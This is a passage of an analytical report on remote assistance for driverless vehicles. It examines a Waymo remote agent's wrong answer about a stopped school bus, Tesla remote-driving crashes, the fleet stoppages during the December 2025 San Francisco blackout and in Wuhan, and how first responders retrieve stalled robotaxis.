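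| "The bus's signals are off" | Its own reading of the lights, which it was unsure of | The signals are on |

McNamara wrote that Waymo's ADS is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe", and that the company tests this with every software release. Wempe's example for Motional was an object in the planned path. Both descriptions fit the first row. The agent in Austin did not suggest a path, and the way past the bus was presumably clear, so a collision check would not have detected a problem.

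Markey's office was therefore right that the case casts doubt on the broad assurance. The narrow one may still be true, because nothing suggests that the car would have ignored a child it could see. But a child can run out from behind a bus too late for any vehicle to stop, and making traffic wait guards against that.

An incident in San Francisco in January 2024 may be a second example of the same gap. A Waymo car that had stopped at a red light started forward before the light changed, then detected a moped crossing the junction and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Some commentators have blamed a remote agent's mistake. Waymo's federal filing, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces, does not mention remote assistance, so it supports only the account of what the car did. Whatever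 made the car start, it detected the moped but did not obey the red light that should have kept it out of the moped's way.

### Crashes while a Tesla agent was driving

Tesla's case is different because its agents can drive. Markey's office attributed the assurance about dangerous advice to every company, but Steakley, writing for Tesla, did not say that the car will refuse a bad command. The letter describes limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the vehicle's health, but an agent can stay within all of these and still steer into a fence.

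Tesla has reported three crashes of this kind to NHTSA, as Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes:

- **Austin, July 2025.** The ADS would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The agent took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- **Austin, January 2026.** A safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The agent took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
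- **Houston, May 2026.** An agent was helping a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Neither Austin car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The safety monitor in the first crash had minor injuries, *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports, and the Houston crash caused only minor damage.

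All three crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving, which probably kept the damage small but did not prevent them. A driver in the car might well have hit the hidden stump too. The crashes into the fence and the barricade are more troubling, because a car that checked for obstacles in the path its remote agent chose should have stopped for both. Tesla has not said whether its cars check for obstacles while an agent is steering, or whether the agent can override that check.

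Tesla does not disclose how often its remote agents take control, so the three crashes it reported after they did could mean a poor record or a good one. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but interventions that ended safely would not appear in crash reports.

Crash reports also leave out wrong answers that happen to do no harm, including the one in Austin. Markey asked all seven companies about any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Only Motional answered directly in its letter, saying it had had none. Waymo replied five weeks after the school-bus case and withheld its incident records as confidential.

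### Why remote agents make mistakes

Research has produced better figures on steering errors than on wrong answers. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses remote driving in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. The safety driver intervened 183 times because of something the remote driver did or failed to do. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) found that in 41 of these cases the car would have left its lane, usually to the left. Less experienced remote drivers were responsible for 34 of the 41.

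Eighteen of the 41 happened below 6 mph, often at junctions or on turns. So driving slowly does not stop people from steering wrongly, though it gives someone more time to correct them. These counts are not error rates, since newer drivers may have done most of the driving.

A person in the driver's seat feels the car tilt, accelerate and bump over things. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) singles out the slope of the road and the vehicle's speed as things drivers judge partly by these sensations. A remote agent has to work out both from a screen. That may have mattered in Houston, where a driver on board would have felt the car go onto the slope.

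Some hazards are also hard to see on camera. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, operators watched video from unmanned ground vehicles patrolling a fence. All the obstacles they missed were holes, which are harder to see on video than objects above ground. When they watched five vehicles at once, they took 4.5 seconds instead of 3 to identify a hazard on the fence, and missed 3% of hazards instead of 2%. The differences were small, and the times varied a lot. Watching and navigating together was too much for one person because switching between the tasks took so much effort. The researchers later added side cameras and a display that helped operators judge the vehicle's width.

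A remote agent who advises a vehicle instead of driving it avoids steering errors. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) argues that advising also demands less attention than remote driving and makes it easier to switch between vehicles, because the agent does not have to learn how each one handles. But the agent still has to understand a new street with every request, and misreading a signal does as much harm when advising as when driving.

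There is less evidence on how often people misjudge what a remote scene means. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, had ten people watch eight driving videos and describe what was happening and what might happen next. This method helps show what people notice, but it gives no error rate for a question like the one in Austin.

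The wording of that question may have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would be harder to misunderstand. Tandon and colleagues say more generally that companies need to formalise guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it unambiguously. Motional's practice of sending a plan for approval carries a different risk, because a hurried agent may approve whatever is on the screen.

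The other traffic may also have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus before the agent replied, which could have suggested that the bus's signals were off. That would have been weak evidence, because many drivers pass stopped school buses illegally. The Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, though the NTSB gives only the order of events.

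Working conditions probably also matter. An agent who waits a long time between requests can lose concentration, and the companies treat this as a real risk in their letters. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla uses software to detect signs of inattention. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Waymo and Motional both include speed in their measures of agent performance. That makes sense when a passenger is waiting, but it could discourage an agent from looking twice at a stopped bus.

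### Guarding against a wrong answer

Training is the least disruptive remedy, and companies already do a lot of it. Motional's programme takes about 60 days. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and suspends an agent's certification after a mistake. Licensing can ensure that agents know the rules of the road, but the agent in Austin was answering a question about what was on the screen.

Even very good remote agents will sometimes be wrong if they answer enough questions. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If 1,000 of those encounters led to a question and agents answered 99.9% of them correctly, they would still give one wrong answer a week.

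A second reviewer would catch some of these mistakes. But both agents would see the same video and read the same prompt, so something like glare on the bus's lights could mislead them both. Suppose each agent gets one such question in 100 wrong. If half of those mistakes come from something that would mislead anyone, both agents would be wrong about once in 200 questions, compared with once in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated.

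A second reviewer doubles the staff time for each question, and the car has to wait for the slower reviewer. A company could limit the extra work and delay by requiring a second opinion only when the first answer would let a stopped car go when the law may require it to stay.

Another approach is for the ADS to treat the answer as evidence and weigh it against its own reading. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents are wrong 1% of the time in either direction. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

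$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

which is far too high to drive past a bus full of children. Had the ADS started at 50%, the chance would fall to 1%. Waymo has not disclosed how its ADS weighs such answers. The method also needs an ADS whose confidence is reliable, and it works less well if the same poor image misleads both the ADS and the agent.

The strictest remedy is one-way authority, under which an agent can tell a vehicle to stop or stay put but cannot override its decision to wait. Under this rule, the car in Austin would have waited until its own system detected that the bus had finished loading. A stop command could also hold a car until roadside staff take over. After traffic cones confused a Waymo car in an earlier incident, the researcher Bryant Walker Smith was surprised that nobody had given that command, according to Stanford CIS's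 *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*.

Applying this rule everywhere would defeat most of the purpose of remote assistance. A car that stopped for an empty bag would stay there until someone came to move it. A stop command can also be wrong, for example on a railway crossing. The rule makes more sense for signals that mean "wait" and normally end soon, such as a school bus's lights or a red traffic light. Even with these signals, a bus that broke down with its stop arm out would hold the car up until a technician arrived.

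A company can also avoid the need to ask a remote agent. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was fixed, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggested using school-bus tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses, or putting safety drivers in the cars. With these measures, Waymo would lose trips at busy times or have to pay drivers. They would protect against both the software fault and the agent's mistake, which more training for agents cannot do.

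## When many vehicles ask for help at once

One remote agent can serve dozens of cars because few of them need help at the same moment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars needing the same kind of help within a few hours, and the agents fell behind.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power failed after a fire at a substation belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. The outage began at 1.09 pm, peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers, Smart Cities Dive reported. Many traffic lights went dark.

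Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car must first get a remote agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. The car waits until an agent has dealt with the request. Waymo (2026) described this process in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless taxi services, and said that agents usually respond promptly.

According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. But the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2.20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and began parking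 its cars or calling them back to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the company had not paused service immediately because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reported that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

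The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which is good evidence that they could usually get through such junctions. Waymo has not published how many of the crossings needed an agent's confirmation or how many followed a long wait.

### Counting the stops

According to Waymo's filing, 829 vehicles operated in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 pm. Some accounts greatly overstate this number. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a similar figure. The larger figure, 1,593, is the number of stops, not vehicles.

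The Commission counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless vehicle stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. There were 1,593 stops and 829 vehicles, so some vehicles must have stopped more than once, as a Waymo spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco. The number of different vehicles that stopped is still unknown.

The stops also did not all happen at dark signals. Waymo said the total may include cars stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed an agent without reviewing each case. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would therefore not give a failure rate.

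The Commission also asked how long the stops had lasted. In January, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. In the filing three weeks later, Waymo gave the number of stops but no waiting times, stating only that responses took "longer than typical". It declined again at the hearing in March. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, the cars stood still for a total of at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times that.

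More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more, someone had to retrieve the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, and that first responders moved a car in two cases. The city recorded at least four cases of first responders moving a car and thinks it missed others. Waymo's "over 96%" allows for at most 63 retrievals, so these counts probably overlap or use slightly different definitions.

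The city's emergency dispatchers also had trouble getting through to Waymo while the cars waited for agents. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and ten minutes after dispatchers called about it, one was still on hold.

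The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. More of them came between 6 and 8 pm than at any other time, after Waymo had suspended its service. SFMTA cautions that the city does not keep these records to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that it is hard to separate those effects from the blackout's. The ambulance is a clearer case. The delay there also affected a patient who was not in the car, although operators argue that an unanswered request only delays a trip.

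### How the queue grows

The number of agents a company needs depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes:

$$\text{agents needed} = \text{requests per minute} \times \text{minutes per request}$$

Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty during the blackout, and it keeps its request rate confidential. The numbers below are therefore only an illustration, using its February figure of about 70 agents.

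Suppose 70 agents receive 80 requests a minute and each request takes 45 seconds. The requests keep 60 agents busy and leave ten free. Now suppose each request takes 60 seconds because the junctions have filled with stuck traffic and are harder to interpret. The same requests would now need 80 agents. The 70 on duty can answer only 70 a minute, so the queue grows by ten every minute while the surge lasts. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait more than four minutes.

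The table adds a case between the two. The first two rows use a standard call-centre formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random.

| Time per request | Agents needed | What happens to a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 45 s | 60 | About one in eight has to wait, for 5 seconds on average |
| 50 s | 67 | More than half have to wait, for 15 seconds on average |
| 60 s | 80 | All have to wait, for more than four minutes after half an hour |

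Average waiting times would therefore give managers little warning. The service still looks healthy with 67 agents' worth of work, but a few more seconds per request are enough to overwhelm it.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fell to 60 a minute but each still took 60 seconds, new requests would keep 60 agents busy. The remaining ten would need half an hour to clear the 300 waiting cars.

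This sketch leaves out that a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Suppose there are 800 cars in the area and each drives for ten minutes between requests, which gives 80 requests a minute when all of them are moving. As some cars stop, fewer requests come in, and the wait levels off at about 26 seconds. But if so many signals are dark that each car drives for only two minutes between requests, the wait levels off at more than eight minutes, and only because about 660 of the 800 cars are stopped in the road and sending no new requests.

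Stopped cars can also create more work for the agents. A car waiting at a junction blocks the vehicles behind it, some of which may be driverless and may send their own requests. The stopped car also makes the scene harder for the next agent to understand.

Waymo's agents form a single pool that serves every city. This is efficient on a normal day, because a quiet evening in Phoenix frees agents for a busy one in Los Angeles. But a surge of requests during a blackout in San Francisco can delay a response to a car in Phoenix. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage, according to a letter from Ryan McNamara published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). This method should work well for a Friday rush hour, but it cannot predict a blackout caused by a substation fire.

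### One cause for many failures

A company can staff for the average number of requests, plus a margin, if its cars get into trouble independently of one another. If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute, about eight will need it, and very rarely more than 20. If one event raises that chance to 20% for every car, about 160 will need help at once, far more than the margin would cover.

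One event can expose many cars at once. Waymo's fleet had just over 2,500 vehicles in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). About a third of them, 829, drove in the area affected by the San Francisco outage.

The substation fire also reduced the help available to the cars. The outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's own facilities lost power, so at about 3 pm the company began returning some cars to the depot. Calls to 911 rose by about 40%, leaving police and firefighters less time to move stopped cars.

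This was an unusual common-cause failure because the agents and their computers kept working. A single event led many cars to request help at once, so a car stuck at a junction could not get help while the agents were busy with other cars. Waymo blamed the volume of requests and did not mention lost connections, so the weakened mobile networks may have added little to the delay.

The usual backups do not protect against a surge in requests. A second mobile network carries requests to the same queue. Waymo has four operations centres and can move work between them if one fails, but a surge reaches all four.

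The vehicle's own fallback did not solve the problem either. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars can drive on and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. In the blackout, some cars waited at junctions instead, perhaps because they were still connected and waiting for an answer. Under a rule like Aurora's, which calls for a safe manoeuvre whenever no answer comes, a Waymo that had waited 30 seconds would have looked for a place to pull over, or crossed when it was confident it could do so safely. Some would still have been stuck, because a car at the front of a queue at a jammed junction may have nowhere to go.

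In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith would class a system as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. Smith sees the jams as evidence that a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a company could argue that pausing in a live junction is good enough.

### North Beach and Wuhan

Two other fleets have come to a halt in public, with different causes.

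On 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped on two narrow streets in North Beach, San Francisco (Fortune, 2023). Cruise first blamed a music festival about four miles away. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* quotes a message in which a Cruise manager told a city supervisor that the festival had affected mobile connections and the remote advisers' ability to route cars.

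Cruise later revised this account, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). The company now said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for a remote adviser. More pedestrians came into contact with it, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The cars started moving again after about 15 minutes. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars.

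Cruise gave both accounts, and in neither did it suggest that it was short of advisers. Ten cars would not overwhelm a reasonably staffed team. If the second account is right, the case shows how one stopped car can stop others, and how a large crowd can congest the streets and the mobile network at once.

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, was much larger. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the road, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). The police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city. It also reported that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions, but the police reported no injuries.

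Passengers had trouble getting help. The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) describes videos of calls to the company that nobody answered. AP reported that one passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone.

The fault in Wuhan seems to have been in Baidu's own system, whereas in San Francisco a blackout, a failure outside Waymo, raised demand for help. It is not known whether Baidu's remote agents were overloaded or cut off, or whether they had any way to move the cars. A shared fault is in one respect worse than a blackout, because it can stop cars that could otherwise have handled the road. Cars in one fleet usually run similar software and depend on the same central services, so a second car of the same type is a poor backup for the first.

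### Fixes that add agents and fixes that remove requests

Philip Koopman saw the blackout as an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). He thought that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but that the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

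The criticism of the timing seems fair. Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after requests surged, and it had some warning from an earlier emergency in the city. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called its hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response.

But the cars' software also contributed. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and said after the blackout that it was refining them to match its current scale. A rule that produces a few requests from a small fleet produces a great many from 800 cars. This can happen without any fault in the code, so someone needed to notice that the rule no longer suited the size of the fleet.

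Waymo has since changed both its operations and its software. The measures affect the queue in different ways:

| Measure | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|
| Extra staff during major incidents | If they include agents, more requests answered per minute |
| Triage | Urgent problems come first, but the total work stays the same |
| Alerts when requests about dark signals jump | Managers can act sooner |
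| Telling cars that an area has no power | Fewer requests about dark signals |
| Suspending service early | Fewer cars on the road, and so fewer requests |

Only the first adds capacity, and it is hard to assess. Cooper told the supervisors that Waymo had improved its staffing for significant incidents but could not give numbers. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said the company can increase remote assistance as demand rises. In the earlier example, Waymo would need more than ten extra agents at work within minutes just to stop the queue growing. A fleet five times as large would need about five times as many agents in the same blackout.

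Triage would have helped the ambulance more than it would have helped the average car. If agents first answer a car that is blocking an emergency vehicle, that car moves sooner and the others wait slightly longer. But Waymo must know which car is in the way, and in December it could hardly have learned that from dispatchers who were on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Cooper admitted the company "did not perform well" in this respect and said it now keeps a line open for large-scale events. State law now requires that callers on such a line reach a person within 30 seconds.

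The most promising way to reduce requests for help during a blackout is to tell the cars about the outage. Waymo can now mark a region as having no power, which tells its cars that signals there may be dark. Jain said that a car with this information does not need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the worked example, the queue would stop growing if requests fell by about an eighth. This fix should easily achieve that if most requests in a blackout concern dark signals.

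Letting a car cross without an agent's confirmation also removes a check that Waymo wanted for some crossings because the car might be wrong. If agents nearly always answered "yes", the confirmation mostly added delay, and little is lost without it. If they sometimes stopped a car from driving into cross traffic, the car now has to avoid that by itself. Waymo knows how often its agents said "no" on 20 December, and publishing that number would show which case is closer to the truth.

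The fix works only if the company notices the outage and gets the message to the cars, which may be difficult if the mobile network has failed too. It also covers only dark signals, so it cannot prevent a surge caused by something else, such as heavy traffic. On 4 July 2026, after these changes, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

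Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. It can also call in more agents or move sessions to another centre. Reducing the number of cars works whatever caused the requests, though cars already carrying passengers still have to finish their trips or stop somewhere safe.

Waymo did something similar in the storms of November 2026. It tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing its Bay Area service at about 11 am on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another broke down elsewhere in the city. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Waymo paused the service the following Monday before more storms arrived. A company can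 have days to clear its cars off the streets before a storm but would have almost no time before an earthquake, so the cars would have to get out of the way while every agent was busy.

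## When someone has to go to the vehicle

More agents and quicker answers help only a car that can still drive. A car stays where it is if it has a flat tyre or an empty battery, or if the ADS can't get through a scene even with an agent's suggestions. Someone then has to go to the car and move it. That may be a company technician or a tow driver, but in an emergency it is often the nearest police officer.

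### From a failed request to a clear road

Waymo describes its procedure most fully in the passenger safety plan it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission as part of its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026). A remote agent first tries to get the car moving with advice, or by playing a recorded message that asks people nearby to make room. If the car still can't drive itself, Waymo may send its Roadside Assistance team or a tow truck. The plan's account of interrupted trips sets no time limit on remote help, so a car could stay in a traffic lane while an agent keeps trying.

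The technician then has to reach the vehicle. On a help page for riders, Waymo promised that Roadside Assistance would arrive "within a few minutes" and drive them to their destination. That may be realistic on an ordinary day in a dense service area, but it is much harder in a traffic jam, because the technician has to get through the same jam. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the Waymos that ran out of power in San Francisco's gridlock of 4 July 2026 blocked traffic for hours. In such a jam, a car that at first needed only a driver may run out of power and need a tow truck.

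Whoever arrives has to make sure the car will stay still, then either switch it to manual mode and drive it away or load it onto a truck. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar cars, recommends a flatbed because towing the car on its own wheels can seriously damage it. The key has to stay inside, the electrical system has to be on, and the crew has to release the transmission's parking lock before loading. If an airbag has gone off, the car disables its own motors, so nobody can drive it away.

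The best published timings come from a shooting in Austin, Texas, early on 1 March 2026. Three people died and 14 went to hospital, as Tandon and colleagues note. A Waymo picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. A bystander filmed the scene for nearly two minutes. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives these times:

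| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A police officer reaches the car | about 30 seconds into the video |
| The officer scans a QR code on the car to call Waymo, and gets in | about 30 seconds |
| The officer and Waymo's staff switch off the ADS, and the officer drives the car into a parking garage | nearly a minute |
| Whole episode, according to Waymo | under three minutes |

The ambulance took another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

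The Austin retrieval was close to a best case, because an officer was already at the scene and followed the procedure in Waymo's training guide, and Waymo answered the call at once. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo averaged five minutes, and the longest lasted 53. A five-minute call would have stretched the Austin retrieval to about seven minutes, and a 53-minute call would have stretched it to almost an hour.

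Response times for company crews are harder to find. The state commission has been asking about stops for years. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists the commission's questions to Cruise and Waymo for a meeting that August. The first was how many times their cars had stopped unexpectedly in the city.

### What each minute costs

A car stopped in a live lane is exposed until someone moves it. If the danger stays roughly constant, then

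$$\text{expected crashes} \approx h \times T$$

where *h* is the crash rate per minute stopped and *T* is the number of minutes. To calculate *h* for robotaxis, a researcher would need to know how long they spend stopped in traffic lanes, which is the figure Waymo withheld for the blackout. The table therefore uses assumed numbers. It supposes that one approaching driver in 100,000 fails to avoid the stopped car, and that drivers take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake hard on a dry road.

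| | City street | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles approaching in the lane | 5 a minute | 25 a minute |
| Speed | 25 mph | 65 mph |
| Distance a driver needs to stop | 26 m | 104 m |
| Chance of a crash in 3 minutes | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Chance of a crash in 40 minutes | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |

The freeway figures are worse only because more vehicles pass. The real difference is probably larger. Compared with 25 mph, a driver at 65 mph has to notice the stopped car from four times as far away, and the same vehicle carries nearly seven times as much energy. So Waymo's 2 mph prompt, which moves a car from a fast lane to the shoulder, could be worth having even if agents hardly ever use it.

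The danger is probably highest in the first minutes, before a queue forms or a police car warns approaching drivers. A queue protects the stopped car but moves some of the risk to whoever is last in line. Retrieving the car also puts people on the road. If the car is empty, the technician who chocks its wheels may be the first person there who could be killed in a crash.

On a city street, a three-minute stop creates only a tiny crash risk. The stopped car may do more harm by delaying someone, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

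A car can also get in the way even when nobody has to fetch it. In Hollywood in December 2025, a Waymo drove past road flares into a street that the fire department had closed for an active fire. It stayed there for about ten minutes, apparently with a passenger, before it turned round and left, according to KABC's *Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood* (2025). If the fire crew had needed the space, opening a door would have kept the car still, in their way.

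### Who controls the car at the scene

Opening any door of a Waymo Jaguar prevents the automated driving system from driving it. Deploying an airbag, setting the parking brake or putting the car in Park does the same. But responders can't use the parking brake or gear selector while the car is in autonomous mode, so the door is their main means of control. Waymo tells crews to keep at least one door open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt power. If the doors are locked, Waymo can unlock them remotely, or the crew can break a window.

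An open door does not physically hold the car in place. Waymo warns that the car can roll whether or not the ADS is on, and tells crews to chock the wheels.

At this stage the ADS won't drive the car, but the responder can't drive it either. To take manual control, the responder calls the hotline or presses one of the buttons on the steering wheel to reach Waymo's staff, gives a name and agency, and asks for manual mode. A caller on the hotline also has to identify the car by its number plate or location, and Waymo may ask for proof of identity. Once the staff have authorised the change, the responder checks that it has worked by trying to change gear or to switch the car on or off. This check has to come before the responder shuts the door to drive away, because the open door may be the only thing keeping the ADS from driving. Culver City Police Department (2024) gives its officers much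 the same instructions.

The authorisation stops just anyone from getting in and driving off. But it also means roadside retrieval can depend on a phone call to the same company whose remote help has just failed. If the hotline is busy or the mobile network is down, a firefighter in the driver's seat could be unable to move the car.

Cutting the power makes the car safe to work around, but a crew that does this too early makes the car harder to move, because it needs 12-volt power to shift out of Park or release its parking brake. For emergencies in which responders can't reach Waymo, the guide tells them to use "appropriate means" to get the car off the road, and warns that this will probably damage the sensors. In practice that probably means pushing or dragging the car, which a fire engine could do, but slowly and roughly.

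The ADS may also drive off before anyone has opened a door. In 2022, police in San Francisco stopped a driverless car that was driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on, according to Tandon and colleagues' incident table. Waymo says it designs its cars to stay still throughout a traffic stop, and its staff can ask the officer whether the car may go. This protection depends on the ADS recognising that the police have stopped it, and Waymo's November recall over traffic directed by hand suggests that responders should not rely on that. An open door is a better safeguard because it works even if the ADS has misunderstood the scene.

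The handover worked well during a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in Woodside, California, on 30 August 2025. The fire jumped the freeway and closed it in both directions. Highway patrol officers turned southbound drivers round and escorted them the wrong way to an exit. A Waymo with a passenger in the back first tried to continue south. An officer phoned Waymo, got permission to drive the car, and took it the wrong way off the freeway to a park-and-ride lot. Waymo later sent a private tow truck to collect it, as The Almanac reported.

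A remote agent could hardly have done the officer's job. The only way out was against the normal direction of traffic, which was safe only because the police controlled the road. The highway patrol stressed that the car was never in autonomous mode while going the wrong way. The tow truck's arrival time hardly mattered, because the officer had already moved the passenger away from the fire and the car off the road.

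### When passengers are inside

If a car can't continue, Waymo's support staff call the riders through the car, and an agent can order another Waymo to finish the trip. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but says they may get out if they think it best. This advice is reasonable on a quiet street, but on a freeway the passenger has to choose between sitting in a car that traffic may hit and walking beside that traffic. Support staff can see little more than the car's cameras show.

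The rules that protect responders can also trap a passenger. A Waymo stops, or stays stopped, if it detects that someone has tampered with its sensors, and it can't drive itself with a door open, so a vandal can hold it in place. Remote staff can play warnings and call 911, but they cannot get between the passenger and the attacker. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported a vandalism incident that left a passenger "helpless and in grave danger". Letting the car drive off with people around it would put those people at risk, so software can't easily fix this problem.

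The door rule also creates retrievals. Passengers often forget to shut the door, and the car then can't leave. Waymo pays tow drivers more than $20 a time, through an app called Honk, to close it, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. The car can also play a message asking a passer-by to do it. This is cheap and usually harmless, but it shows that even a small problem can be impossible to fix remotely.

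Sleeping passengers cause more work for the emergency services. A taxi driver can shake someone awake, but a remote agent can only talk through the speakers and look through the cabin cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require a call to 911. Dispatchers in Austin treat the case as a possible heart attack if the agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, an Austin official said in Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. The calls are still justified because the agent can't tell which passengers need to go to hospital, but an ambulance crew has to go to the vehicle to check.

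### Who does the work

San Francisco officials think too much of this work falls on public responders. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the supervisors' hearing in March 2026 that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". She called this untenable because it can delay help for people in life-threatening emergencies, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

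Waymo points to its field teams and reports that it has trained over 35,000 first responders in person at more than 150 agencies. It has also produced an online course with GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices. Ambulance crews and tow operators can take the course too. But according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at the hearing accepted the city's view that first responders were relied on too much to remove disabled cars.

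The blackout figures partly support both sides. Waymo's staff and tow trucks seem to have made most of the retrievals, even if responders moved more cars than the company counted. But Waymo acknowledged that its total includes cars that had already parked out of the way of traffic. Responders are more likely to move the cars blocking something urgent, such as the one in front of the burning substation, and they have to do it when they have the least time to spare.

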